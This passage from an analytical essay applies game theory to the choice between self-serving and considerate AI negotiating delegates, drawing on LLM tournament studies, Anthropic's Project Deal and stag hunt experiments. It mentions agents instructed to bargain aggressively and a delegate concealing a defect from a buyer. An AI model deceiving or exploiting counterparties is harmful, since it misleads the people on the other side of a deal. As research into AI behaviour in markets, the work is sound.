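The cooperation rates confirm this. A player who defects against a cooperator scores 5 points more than the cooperator, and otherwise the two players score the same. The gap between their average payoffs must therefore be five times the gap between their cooperation rates. The aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds and their cooperative opponents in 37 per cent, which implies a payoff gap of 0.55 points. The gap in the payoff table is 0.54.

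The last three columns below are differences between published averages from Willis and colleagues, treating the aggressive attitude as the self-serving delegate and the cooperative attitude as the considerate one. Willis and colleagues don't sort their results into the four games.

| Strategies | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Delegate-choice game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 | −0.91 | 0.26 | Assurance game |
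| GPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 | −0.42 | −0.33 | Considerate is dominant |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.65 | −0.53 | −0.43 | Considerate is dominant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.56 | −1.57 | 0.15 | Assurance game |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.87 | −0.68 | −0.23 | Considerate is dominant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.64 | −0.40 | −0.38 | Considerate is dominant |

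None of the six games of choosing a delegate is a prisoner's dilemma, although every round of the underlying game is one. The critical share in the two assurance games is 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 9 per cent for Claude. Using the neutral attitude as the considerate delegate doesn't change the classification in any row, because the neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones.

The theory of repeated games predicts negative greed, since 1,000 rounds leave plenty of time to retaliate. The size of fear is more surprising. If tit for tat played constant defectors for 1,000 rounds, fear would average only 0.001 per round, but it was 0.26 for GPT-4o's Default strategies. This was partly because the aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 30 per cent of rounds and so earned much more than 1.

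The Refine prompt, a form of self-criticism, made GPT-4o's aggressive strategies more cooperative. Willis and colleagues worry that this makes aggressive strategies more viable, and it did reduce the loss from using one against a cooperative opponent from 0.91 to 0.42. But it also removed the need to use an aggressive strategy as protection against an aggressive opponent, since a cooperative strategy earned 2.53 against such an opponent and an aggressive one earned only 2.20.

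#### When moves go wrong

In a second set of matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to the opposite one. Greed was negative for both models and all three prompts. Fear was negative in five of the six cases and zero for Claude's Prose strategies, which earned 2.19 against an aggressive opponent whether they were aggressive or cooperative. Willis and colleagues describe the aggressive attitude as dominated in all six cases. But greed and fear were each only 0.03 below zero for Claude's Refine strategies, and the payoffs have no error estimates, so those two results could easily be due to chance.

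The errors cut the payoffs of two of Claude's cooperative Default strategies from 2.99 to 2.07 each, because accidental defections led to retaliation. Even so, the errors gave nobody a reason to choose an aggressive strategy.

#### Which attitude takes over

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 players. After everyone had played everyone else, the simulation copied one player, favouring those with higher scores, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. They ran the process 100 times for each starting mix, so each percentage below has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

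If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, aggressive players' chance of taking over would roughly equal their starting share of the population. In runs without errors, they took over 4 to 19 per cent of the time when they started as a third of the population and 35 to 66 per cent of the time when they started as two thirds. The highest result, 66 per cent, came from GPT-4o's Default strategies, because with those strategies the population started almost exactly at the break-even point. With eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, an aggressive player's average payoffs against the other 11 add up to 21.37, and a cooperative player's add up to 21.38.

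That point is higher than the critical share of 22 per cent because nobody plays against themselves. In a group of 12, a cooperative player has one fewer cooperative opponent than an aggressive player does. The critical share is therefore only a rough guide in a small market.

Errors made aggressive takeovers more common in nearly every case, even though they removed the payoff advantage of aggression. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognise, so players retaliate less. Another possible reason is that errors brought the attitudes' scores closer together, which left more to chance. Of the 12 results, 11 moved towards the aggressive players' starting share. The exception was GPT-4o's Default population with an aggressive majority, where errors turned fear from positive to negative and takeovers fell from 66 to 59 per cent.

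### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now well out of date. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, using the same game, attitudes and prompts. The table gives greed first and then fear, again calculated from the published payoffs, which cover only matches without errors:

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.09, −0.89 | −0.18, −0.34 | −1.08, −0.27 |
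| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.76, −0.01 | −0.71, 0.02 | −0.78, 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.60, −0.41 | −0.28, −0.10 | −1.01, 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −1.92, −0.06 | −1.42, −0.28 | −0.52, −0.41 |

Greed is negative in all 12 cases, so there is still no prisoner's dilemma. Fear is positive in three, which makes them assurance games, and the considerate delegate is dominant in the other nine. Several of these classifications are uncertain, including those for two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompts, where fear is within 0.02 of zero and a different set of 25 strategies might well reverse its sign. The two clearer assurance games both come from the Prose prompt, with critical shares of 28 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

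Zúñiga Bolívar summarizes each case by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies against all three attitudes by that of cooperative strategies. This ratio can't replace the sign test, because an average can obscure a single comparison in which the aggressive strategy does better. The ratio is 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's Refine strategies, where the considerate delegate is dominant, and only 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose strategies, which form an assurance game with one such comparison.

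In the population simulations, this time with 500 runs for each starting mix, aggressive players again took over less often than their starting share when there were no errors. When they began as two thirds of the population and moves could go wrong, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Only three cases were above two thirds: Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt (77 per cent) and the Refine prompt (73 per cent), and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Prose prompt (70 per cent). These are the same three cases in which fear was positive without errors, which suggests that the sign of fear helps predict where aggression persists, although the 70 per cent result is within sampling error of two thirds.

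The differences between providers are harder to interpret. Each provider's model turned its own strategies into code, so a model may seem aggressive only because it made more programming mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that the results apply to one set of strategies per model and might not hold for others the same model could write.

Both experiments gave delegates 1,000 rounds with the same opponent, which favours considerate strategies, so they provide little evidence about a one-off sale between strangers. In 2026, Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated group games in which assistants couldn't single out a free-rider. The results were much worse, and Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models made outcomes in these games worse. It is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the games and how much from the way the populations changed.

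### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's Project Deal used real goods and messier negotiations. Claude first interviewed 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without checking back with anyone. In the run that determined who actually got what, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

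Some employees wanted a friendly negotiator, while others asked for one that would start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). When their items sold, they went for about 6 dollars more than other sellers' items, but the gap fell to about 1 dollar after adjusting for their higher asking prices (p = 0.28). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.78).

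The buyers' estimate and its p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from paying about 3.30 dollars less to paying 4.50 dollars more. The median price was 12 dollars, so aggressive instructions might have saved or cost buyers a lot, and the estimate doesn't establish that T equals R.

Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't settle which game this is, because the comparison pools all the agents that an aggressive agent dealt with. In Ana and Ben's assurance game, the two kinds of delegate earn the same on average when half the market is considerate. An aggressive delegate would earn less than a considerate one against considerate counterparts and more against aggressive ones, so disposition would appear not to matter overall. Estimating greed would require a separate analysis of deals with considerate counterparts.

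The employees also chose their own instructions. People who wanted an aggressive agent set asking prices about 26 dollars higher than the others did, so the groups differed in at least one way besides their instructions. The employees were also trading with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic didn't try to make competitive. Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring their instructions, and points to one that haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. But adopting a cowboy's voice doesn't show that an agent will bluff or hold out for a better price. Anthropic also cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

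#### A better model

In two of its four parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with even odds. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, Opus got 2.68 dollars more for the same item as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. All three effects were statistically significant. People hardly noticed the difference, though. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed-model run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. If principals can't tell that their delegate is doing badly, they are unlikely to switch, which would slow any unraveling.

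The choice between a strong model and a weak one could be a prisoner's dilemma even if neither model is more considerate than the other. Suppose Opus cost each user an extra dollar per deal. After paying that fee, a seller would gain 1.68 dollars by switching to Opus and a buyer would gain 1.45 dollars, whichever model the other side used. But if both switched, the price would rise by only 23 cents, so both would be worse off after the fee. This calculation leaves out any additional deals Opus might make, which could be worth more than the fee.

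### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Project Deal couldn't compare people who had an agent with people who bargained for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in an online experiment with 243 participants in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately decided whether to accept.

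Every group played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. All three kinds ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the maximum possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help). Access to an advisor or a coach made no clear difference. Even so, 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the advisor if they played again, and only 19 per cent said they would choose the delegate.

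Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to people editing the model's suggestions. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5 per cent of players changed a proposal after the coach commented on it. When principals can revise each move, the other side may face a different disposition from the one they chose.

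Players who never used the delegate for proposals gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier all-human experiment, and slightly more than the delegate's users in the same games. This result matters most for the payoffs, because a delegate that exploited people would leave non-users worse off. Proposals that people wrote themselves also created more value when delegates were available.

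The evidence for this benefit is weak. The p-value was 0.054, or 0.16 after correction, and players chose whether to use the delegate, so better bargainers may have preferred to play on their own. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this self-selection explains at least part of the gain, because non-users gained nothing in the advisor games, where about as many AI proposals were accepted and their quality was similar.

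The experiment also can't be used to estimate R, T, S and P, since everyone had access to the same agent and no one could choose a more ruthless one. The game leaves little room for exploitation, because players know what each chip is worth to them and can refuse any trade that would make them worse off. Ben has less protection if Ana's delegate doesn't mention the crack in the soundboard.

### Games with more than two delegates to choose from

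Real buyers will have more than two delegates to choose from. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show how to extend the payoff table to larger sets of delegates. Their "meta-game" is the same idea as the delegate-choice game. Their data come from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion that researchers had collected earlier to compare language models.

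For each set of market rules, the table has a row for every model one principal could choose and a column for every model the other could choose. Each cell holds the average payoffs from the games those two models played under those rules. With all 13 models in the data, the table has 169 cells. A computer program then finds the Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, in which principals choose between models at random. This method doesn't require anyone to judge beforehand which models are considerate.

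Shapira and colleagues used this to study what happens when a company releases a new model. They added a regulator that picks the market rules whose equilibrium is fairest or most efficient. In one example, two principals earn 0.49 and 0.50, and then a fifth model becomes available. The first principal would use it under the existing rules, and the outcome would be less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Under the new rules nobody uses the fifth model, but the principals earn 0.52 and 0.46.

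The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect. They compared more than 50,000 releases for each kind of game and each of the regulator's goals. In up to about 30 per cent of the cases where one principal gained and the other lost, the regulator had changed the rules and nobody used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common, raising the rate from 25 to about 41 per cent in bargaining games with a regulator whose goal was fairness.

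A delegate can affect the outcome even if no one chooses it. A sign test covers only the delegates on sale when someone runs it, so a new self-serving model that exploits considerate delegates better than existing self-serving models do could turn greed from negative to positive.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The options are 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they differ in skill as well as disposition. To separate the effects of skill and disposition, researchers would need to give each model both considerate and self-serving instructions and offer each version as a separate option.

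The other obstacle is that when a game has several equilibria, Shapira and colleagues average the payoffs across them. Ana and Ben's assurance game has three, counting the mixed equilibrium in which each picks a considerate delegate half the time. The equilibria give each player 3, 1 and 1.5, which average about 1.83. No equilibrium gives that payoff, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that the players could end up with either 3 or 1. Listing the equilibria separately would be better for a diagnosis.

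### What people choose

Payoffs show which delegate would benefit a principal, but people may choose a different one. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, participants played a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that everyone lost it.

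In one version, 90 participants each chose one of five programmed agents to play for them. Three agents contributed a fixed amount every round: 0, 2 or 4. A "compensator" contributed only if the others had put in 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent only if they had put in 10 or more. In another version, 48 participants programmed their own agents by setting a threshold and how much to contribute above, at and below it.

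Thirteen of the 15 groups that chose an agent reached the target (87 per cent), as did seven of the eight groups that programmed one (87.5 per cent). In an earlier experiment where people played for themselves, eight of 12 groups succeeded (66.7 per cent). With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance. Comparing 13 of 15 with eight of 12, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.36. The study later appeared in a journal as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022).

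The most popular agents were the one that always contributed 2 and the compensator. Fewer people chose the agent that never contributed than expected from a model of how people play the game themselves. The researchers see this as a bias towards agents that benefit the group. In a survey, most participants said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success.

But someone who cared only about money might have made the same choice. Compare the agent that always contributes 2 with the one that never contributes, in expected units kept:

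| | The other five agents always contribute 2 | The other five agents never contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent always contributes 2 | R = 20 | S = 2 |
| Own agent never contributes | T = 4 | P = 4 |

If the other five contribute 2 every round, they reach only 100, so a free-rider would cause the group to miss the target. The free-rider would then have a 10 per cent chance of keeping its 40 units, for an average of 4. Greed is therefore −16 and fear is 2, so the choice between these two agents is an assurance game.

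Contributing is worthwhile only with a lot of confidence in others, because a single free-rider ruins the result. If a share x of agents always contribute 2, the other five all do so with probability x⁵. The contributing agent then has the higher expected payoff if 20x⁵ + 2(1 − x⁵) > 4, which requires x above about 64 per cent.

The incentives change if some people choose generous agents. Suppose one of the other five agents contributes 4 every round and the rest contribute 2. They reach 120 on their own, so a free-rider keeps all 40 units. An agent that contributed 2 every round would keep only 22, even though it could stop a round early. Whether free-riding earns more therefore depends on which considerate agents the others choose.

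#### Agents that people program themselves

A larger experiment set the risk of losing everything at 50 per cent instead of 90. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units. Some played for themselves, and others programmed an agent to respond to the average contribution of the rest of the group in the previous round. Each group then played an unannounced second game, for which people could reprogram their agents.

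At this level of risk, the calculation for the same two agents gives R = T = P = 20 and S = 10. Greed is zero, and the group gains nothing on average by reaching the target instead of taking the risk. People who cared only about average earnings would have no reason to contribute, though cautious people might prefer a certain 20 to an even chance of 40 or nothing. Lowering the risk further would make greed positive, but P would then exceed R, so the game would be deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma.

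When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them but didn't succeed more often. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 per cent of the groups without agents succeeded, compared with about half of those with agents. Terrucha and colleagues attribute this gap to imprecise programming. People who play for themselves can add a little more near the end if the group is falling short, but people who use an agent can't correct it during the game.

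The second game gives some evidence about how principals react to failure. People whose agents had been in a failed group raised their contributions much more than people whose agents had been in a successful one. The unraveling argument assumes instead that people who lose out switch to self-serving delegates to protect themselves. But many of the failed groups had come close to the target, so their members may have seen a mistake to correct rather than a free-rider to guard against. The groups also stayed together, whereas someone exploited in a large market usually faces strangers next time.

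#### Why the choices don't reveal the game

A market full of self-serving delegates is consistent with both games. So is a market full of considerate delegates, because people might trust each other in an assurance game, or they might dislike exploiting others even though the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. We can't tell the games apart from observed choices, because those choices depend on what people expect others to do as well as on the payoffs.

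Asking people what they expect others to choose helps show which game they are playing, but doesn't settle it. If those who expect considerate delegates also choose them, they may be responding to their expectations, as they would in an assurance game. Or they may be kind people who assume that others are like them and who would have chosen a considerate delegate anyway.

A more direct method is to have people choose conditionally. An experimenter would ask Ana which delegate she wants if Ben's is considerate and which if Ben's is self-serving. Her answers show which game she thinks she is in, given everything she cares about. Matching Ben's delegate both times fits an assurance game, while choosing a self-serving one both times fits a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

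To give people a reason to answer truthfully, the experimenter can also ask each person for a single unconditional choice. A coin toss then decides whose unconditional choice counts, and the other person gets the delegate they said they would choose in response. Economists call this the strategy method. Participants would need to see measured payoffs first, or their answers would reflect guesses about how the delegates perform.

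The agents in Terrucha and colleagues' experiment come close to this. Of the 284 people who programmed an agent, only 16 gave it a completely fixed pattern of contributions. The other 94 per cent made its contributions depend on what the group did. This shows that people want delegates that respond to others' moves, as tit for tat does, but not whether they would still want one if they knew that everyone else had chosen a delegate that never contributed.

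## Which outcome to expect when there are two equilibria

In an assurance game, which of the two equilibria people reach depends on what they expect of each other. The payoffs only partly determine those expectations, so knowing that the choice of a delegate is an assurance game doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In an assurance game, the equilibrium with considerate delegates is always payoff dominant.

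In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff for a player who has no idea what the other will do and so treats both choices as equally likely. Choosing a considerate delegate is risk dominant if (R + S)/2 > (T + P)/2, which rearranges to R − T > P − S. This condition holds exactly when the critical share is below one half.

The recognition example, in which a considerate delegate identifies a self-serving one with probability q, can go either way:

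| q | T | S | Considerate, at even odds | Self-serving, at even odds | Critical share | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 20% | Considerate |
| 0.55 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 1.775 | 1.9 | 69% | Self-serving |

R is 3 and P is 1 in both rows. The two criteria agree when q is 0.75 and conflict when it is 0.55. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave priority to payoff dominance, since rational players can all see that they would be better off at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that an argument by Robert Aumann had persuaded him to use only risk dominance.

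### Starting just above or just below the critical share

Suppose q is 0.55, so the critical share is about 69 per cent. Each month, a tenth of principals reconsider their choice and pick whichever kind of delegate currently has the higher expected payoff.

The outcome depends on what share of delegates are considerate at the start. If 72 per cent are, a considerate delegate earns 0.018 more than a self-serving one, so everyone who reconsiders picks a considerate delegate, and the share rises to 92 per cent after a year. If 66 per cent are, a self-serving delegate earns 0.021 more, and the considerate share falls to 19 per cent after a year.

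Another market starts at 66 per cent, like the second, but its q is 0.4, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma.

| Month | Considerate share in both markets | Self-serving delegate's lead, assurance game | Self-serving delegate's lead, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 35% | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 19% | 0.33 | 0.56 |

In both markets, everyone who reconsiders picks a self-serving delegate, so the shares are identical. Self-serving delegates also earn more every month in both markets, and their lead grows. Someone watching the assurance game unravel could easily conclude that self-serving delegates will always win.

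Good payoff data would help. In the assurance game, the self-serving delegate's lead shrinks by 0.65 as the considerate share rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and extending the line puts the lead at zero when that share is 69 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lead would still be 0.4 if everyone else had a considerate delegate. But these estimates require payoffs that change linearly with the considerate share and are measured precisely.

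A more direct test is to show principals that enough of the others are considerate and see whether they switch back to considerate delegates. A marketplace could match some randomly chosen principals almost entirely with considerate delegates and tell them so in advance. If 90 per cent of the delegates they meet are considerate, switching back gains them 0.135 per meeting in the assurance game and loses them 0.42 in the prisoner's dilemma. If they switch back, that is good evidence of an assurance game. If they don't, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may also not believe the marketplace, or the critical share may be above 90 per cent.

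#### When people sometimes choose at random

A market can also cross the critical share by accident. Suppose Ana deals with 20 other principals who occasionally pick the wrong delegate. At q = 0.55, if all 20 normally have considerate delegates, seven have to switch at once before Ana's best reply changes, compared with 14 if all 20 normally have self-serving delegates. Moving to the self-serving equilibrium therefore takes fewer mistakes than leaving it. At q = 0.75, it takes 17 mistakes to move Ana away from a considerate delegate but only five to move her towards one.

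Evolutionary theories from the early 1990s use this kind of reasoning to predict that populations will end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Getting there can take a very long time, though. If each of the 20 makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, seven or more make one together only about once in 30,000 rounds. But delegates from the same provider don't change independently, and a single software update could switch seven of them at once.

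The outcome may also depend on how people learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares cultural learning with learning based on beliefs about what others will do. In its model, as the stakes grow arbitrarily large, cultural learning always leads to an efficient equilibrium, while belief-based learning never does.

### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

Risk dominance can matter even if nobody makes mistakes. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two choices, careful reasoning leads both players to the risk-dominant choice as these errors shrink toward zero.

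In an example adapted from *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000), a self-serving delegate always earns 0. A considerate delegate earns θ if the other side's delegate is also considerate and θ − 1 if it isn't. The considerate delegate is dominant if θ is above 1, and the self-serving one is dominant if θ is below 0. In between, the choice is an assurance game in which the critical share of considerate delegates is 1 − θ.

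Ana and Ben each have their own estimate of θ, and neither knows the other's.

1. If Ana's estimate is below 0, she picks a self-serving delegate whatever she expects Ben to do. Ben does the same.
2. Suppose Ana's estimate is just above 0. Ben's is about as likely to be below hers as above it, so there's nearly an even chance that his is below 0 and that he picks a self-serving delegate. A considerate delegate would earn her about −1/2 on average, so she picks a self-serving one too.
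3. Ben reasons the same way, so both now pick self-serving delegates up to some estimate above 0. That makes a considerate delegate a bad bet at slightly higher estimates as well, and the cut-off keeps rising.
4. It stops rising at 1/2. If Ana's estimate is exactly at Ben's cut-off, she thinks he is equally likely to choose either delegate. A considerate delegate then earns her the cut-off minus 1/2, which is zero when the cut-off is 1/2.
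5. The same reasoning works downwards from estimates above 1, where a considerate delegate is dominant. It also stops at 1/2.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off rises from 0 to about 0.15, then 0.25, 0.31 and 0.36, and approaches 0.5. With smaller errors, it takes more steps to approach the same limit. Ana and Ben could both be nearly certain that θ is 0.4 and still choose self-serving delegates, although considerate ones would have earned them 0.4 each instead of nothing. Morris and Shin get the same cut-off for a very large group in which each player's payoff depends on the share of others who cooperate, which is closer to a market for delegates.

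The argument needs some cases where the self-serving delegate is dominant and some where the considerate one is. In the recognition example, the self-serving delegate is dominant when q is below 1/2, but the considerate one isn't dominant at any q below 1. If principals are unsure only about q, steps 1 to 4 still rule out considerate delegates when q is below 0.6. But step 5 has to start from cases where considerate delegates are dominant, so they aren't guaranteed when q is above 0.6. They would be if principals thought there was some chance that considerate delegates were dominant. This is plausible, since they were dominant in most of the cases measured with newer language models.

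#### Whether people reason this way

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) tested a simplified version of this theory on students in Barcelona. Each player chose between a safe option, which paid X whatever the other player did, and a risky option, which paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. X could be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and each player saw only a signal that narrowed down its value. Under the theory, four steps of reasoning lead to the safe option for every signal.

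Over 50 rounds, the students mostly moved towards the safe choice, but they did so by learning from what others did rather than by working through the steps. Players with the lowest signal, meaning that X was 50 or 60, made the risky choice 33 per cent of the time. Players who knew that X was 50 made it 62 per cent of the time. Uncertainty may have pushed people towards the risk-dominant choice, though part of the gap could come from the cases where X was 60.

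The researchers then reduced the stakes. When X was at its lowest, choosing wrongly now lost a player 12 or 20 points instead of 30 or 50, but the critical share was still 62.5 per cent. Some groups still hadn't settled on the safe choice after 50 rounds, and players with the lowest signal made the risky choice 73 per cent of the time. Principals may also be slow to adjust when the two kinds of delegate earn nearly the same.

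### How people play stag hunts in the laboratory

Stag hunt experiments test whether the critical share predicts behaviour. Hunting stag corresponds to choosing a considerate delegate, and hunting hare to choosing a self-serving one. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments and ran a new experiment. In its main version, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round.

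Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each. Only T, the payoff from hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and S, the payoff from hunting stag alone, varied between games. Here are five of the 16:

| T | S | Critical share | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
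| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |

People generally chose stag more often when the critical share was lower, and the differences between games grew as they gained experience. The critical shares in the first and fourth games are close to those in the recognition example at q = 0.75 and q = 0.55. Nearly everyone ended up choosing stag in one of these two games and hare in the other.

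Risk dominance is still an unreliable guide. Stag was risk dominant in the third game, but only 40 per cent chose it in the last round. In a game with a critical share of 43 per cent, one group of students reached stag rates above 90 per cent while another fell below 20 per cent. In the earlier experiments, the proportion choosing stag in the eighth round of games where hare was risk dominant ranged from none to everyone across sessions.

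The most surprising result is in the last game in the table, where half of the students still chose stag in round 15 despite a critical share of 80 per cent. A likely reason is that hunting stag alone lost them only 20 points. In another game, hunting stag alone lost students 50 points, and only 19 per cent chose stag even though the critical share was lower, at 53 per cent. The size of fear (P − S) therefore seems to affect choices directly, not only through the critical share.

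At q = 0.55, a considerate delegate loses 0.45 by meeting a self-serving one, but mutual consideration is worth 2 more than mutual selfishness. In the fourth laboratory game, the loss was 50 points and the gain only 30. People choosing delegates might therefore be more willing to take the risk than the students were.

Dal Bó and colleagues also had other students play a single stag hunt throughout. These students chose stag more often than those who played the same game along with 15 other games. In one of the stag hunts played throughout, the critical share was 62 per cent, and the stag rate still rose with experience to a high level. Paying people in lottery tickets, which was meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, made little difference.

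Past failures matter too, but perhaps less than they seem to. A group that starts badly may keep doing badly because of who is in it rather than how it started. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* reports an experiment that separated these explanations by assigning players' histories at random. A history of inefficient play made it harder to reach the efficient equilibrium, but comparisons without random assignment had exaggerated the effect. A market full of self-serving delegates may therefore be easier to change than its history suggests.

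### Whether a promise to cooperate means anything

Ana and Ben could tell each other that they will choose considerate delegates. Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may carry no information. His example is a stag hunt with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. If Ana plans to hunt stag, she wants Ben to hunt stag too, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants him to hunt stag, because she gets 8 instead of 7. She will promise to hunt stag either way, so Ben learns nothing from her promise.

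The objection applies whenever T is greater than P. This is true in the recognition example for any q below 1, since even a principal with a self-serving delegate gains if the other side's delegate is considerate.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talking would help anyway. If Ana thinks Ben will believe her, she does best by keeping her promise, which gets her 9 rather than 8. Farrell had also suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if Ana decides what to do before she makes the promise, but less clear if she decides afterwards.

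Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found some support for Aumann in an experiment with 160 people in Manchester. Both players announced what they intended to do and then chose. Announcements raised mutual cooperation from 2 to 70 per cent in a game where T equalled P, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in a game where T was greater than P. People promised to cooperate about equally often in both games. But after both players had promised, they cooperated in more than 96 per cent of choices in the first game and fewer than half in the second.

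Charness got a much more hopeful result in Barcelona, using stag hunts with critical shares from 67 to 88 per cent. Only one player in each pair sent a written message before choosing. Both players cooperated 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without messages. When he used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, the rate was 84 per cent, so the payoffs don't explain why the two studies' results differ. Charness doesn't claim to know the reason. Two-way messages may be harder to interpret, or the participants may have had different expectations of each other.

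He also tested Farrell's suggestion by having senders choose before they wrote their message. Both players then cooperated only 38 per cent of the time, and this rate varied greatly between groups. Ana would be in a similar position if her delegate were already running when she told Ben that it was considerate.

Charness's prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly how the two games differ. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative. The same kind of message nearly always worked in the stag hunts, but it had almost no effect when breaking the promise paid more. So people who respond to reassurance by cooperating, and keep cooperating, are probably in an assurance game.

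People may be more convinced by what someone has done than by what they say they will do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared messages with information about a partner's previous move in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken. Information about past moves was more effective where the game gave players reason to distrust messages.

### When one cooperative agent changes the outcome

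Someone may also do better by cooperating without waiting for reassurance, if the other side adapts. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), using software agents that learned by trial and error, before people had language models bargain for them. Selfish agents learned to maximise their own reward, while prosocial agents learned to maximise an average of their own reward and their partner's.

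Suppose two agents get 2 each if both hunt stag, an agent that hunts hare always gets 1, and one that hunts stag alone loses 2. A selfish agent hunts stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. For an agent that gives its own and its partner's rewards equal weight, the threshold is only 37.5 per cent, because leaving its partner to hunt stag alone is as bad as hunting stag alone itself.

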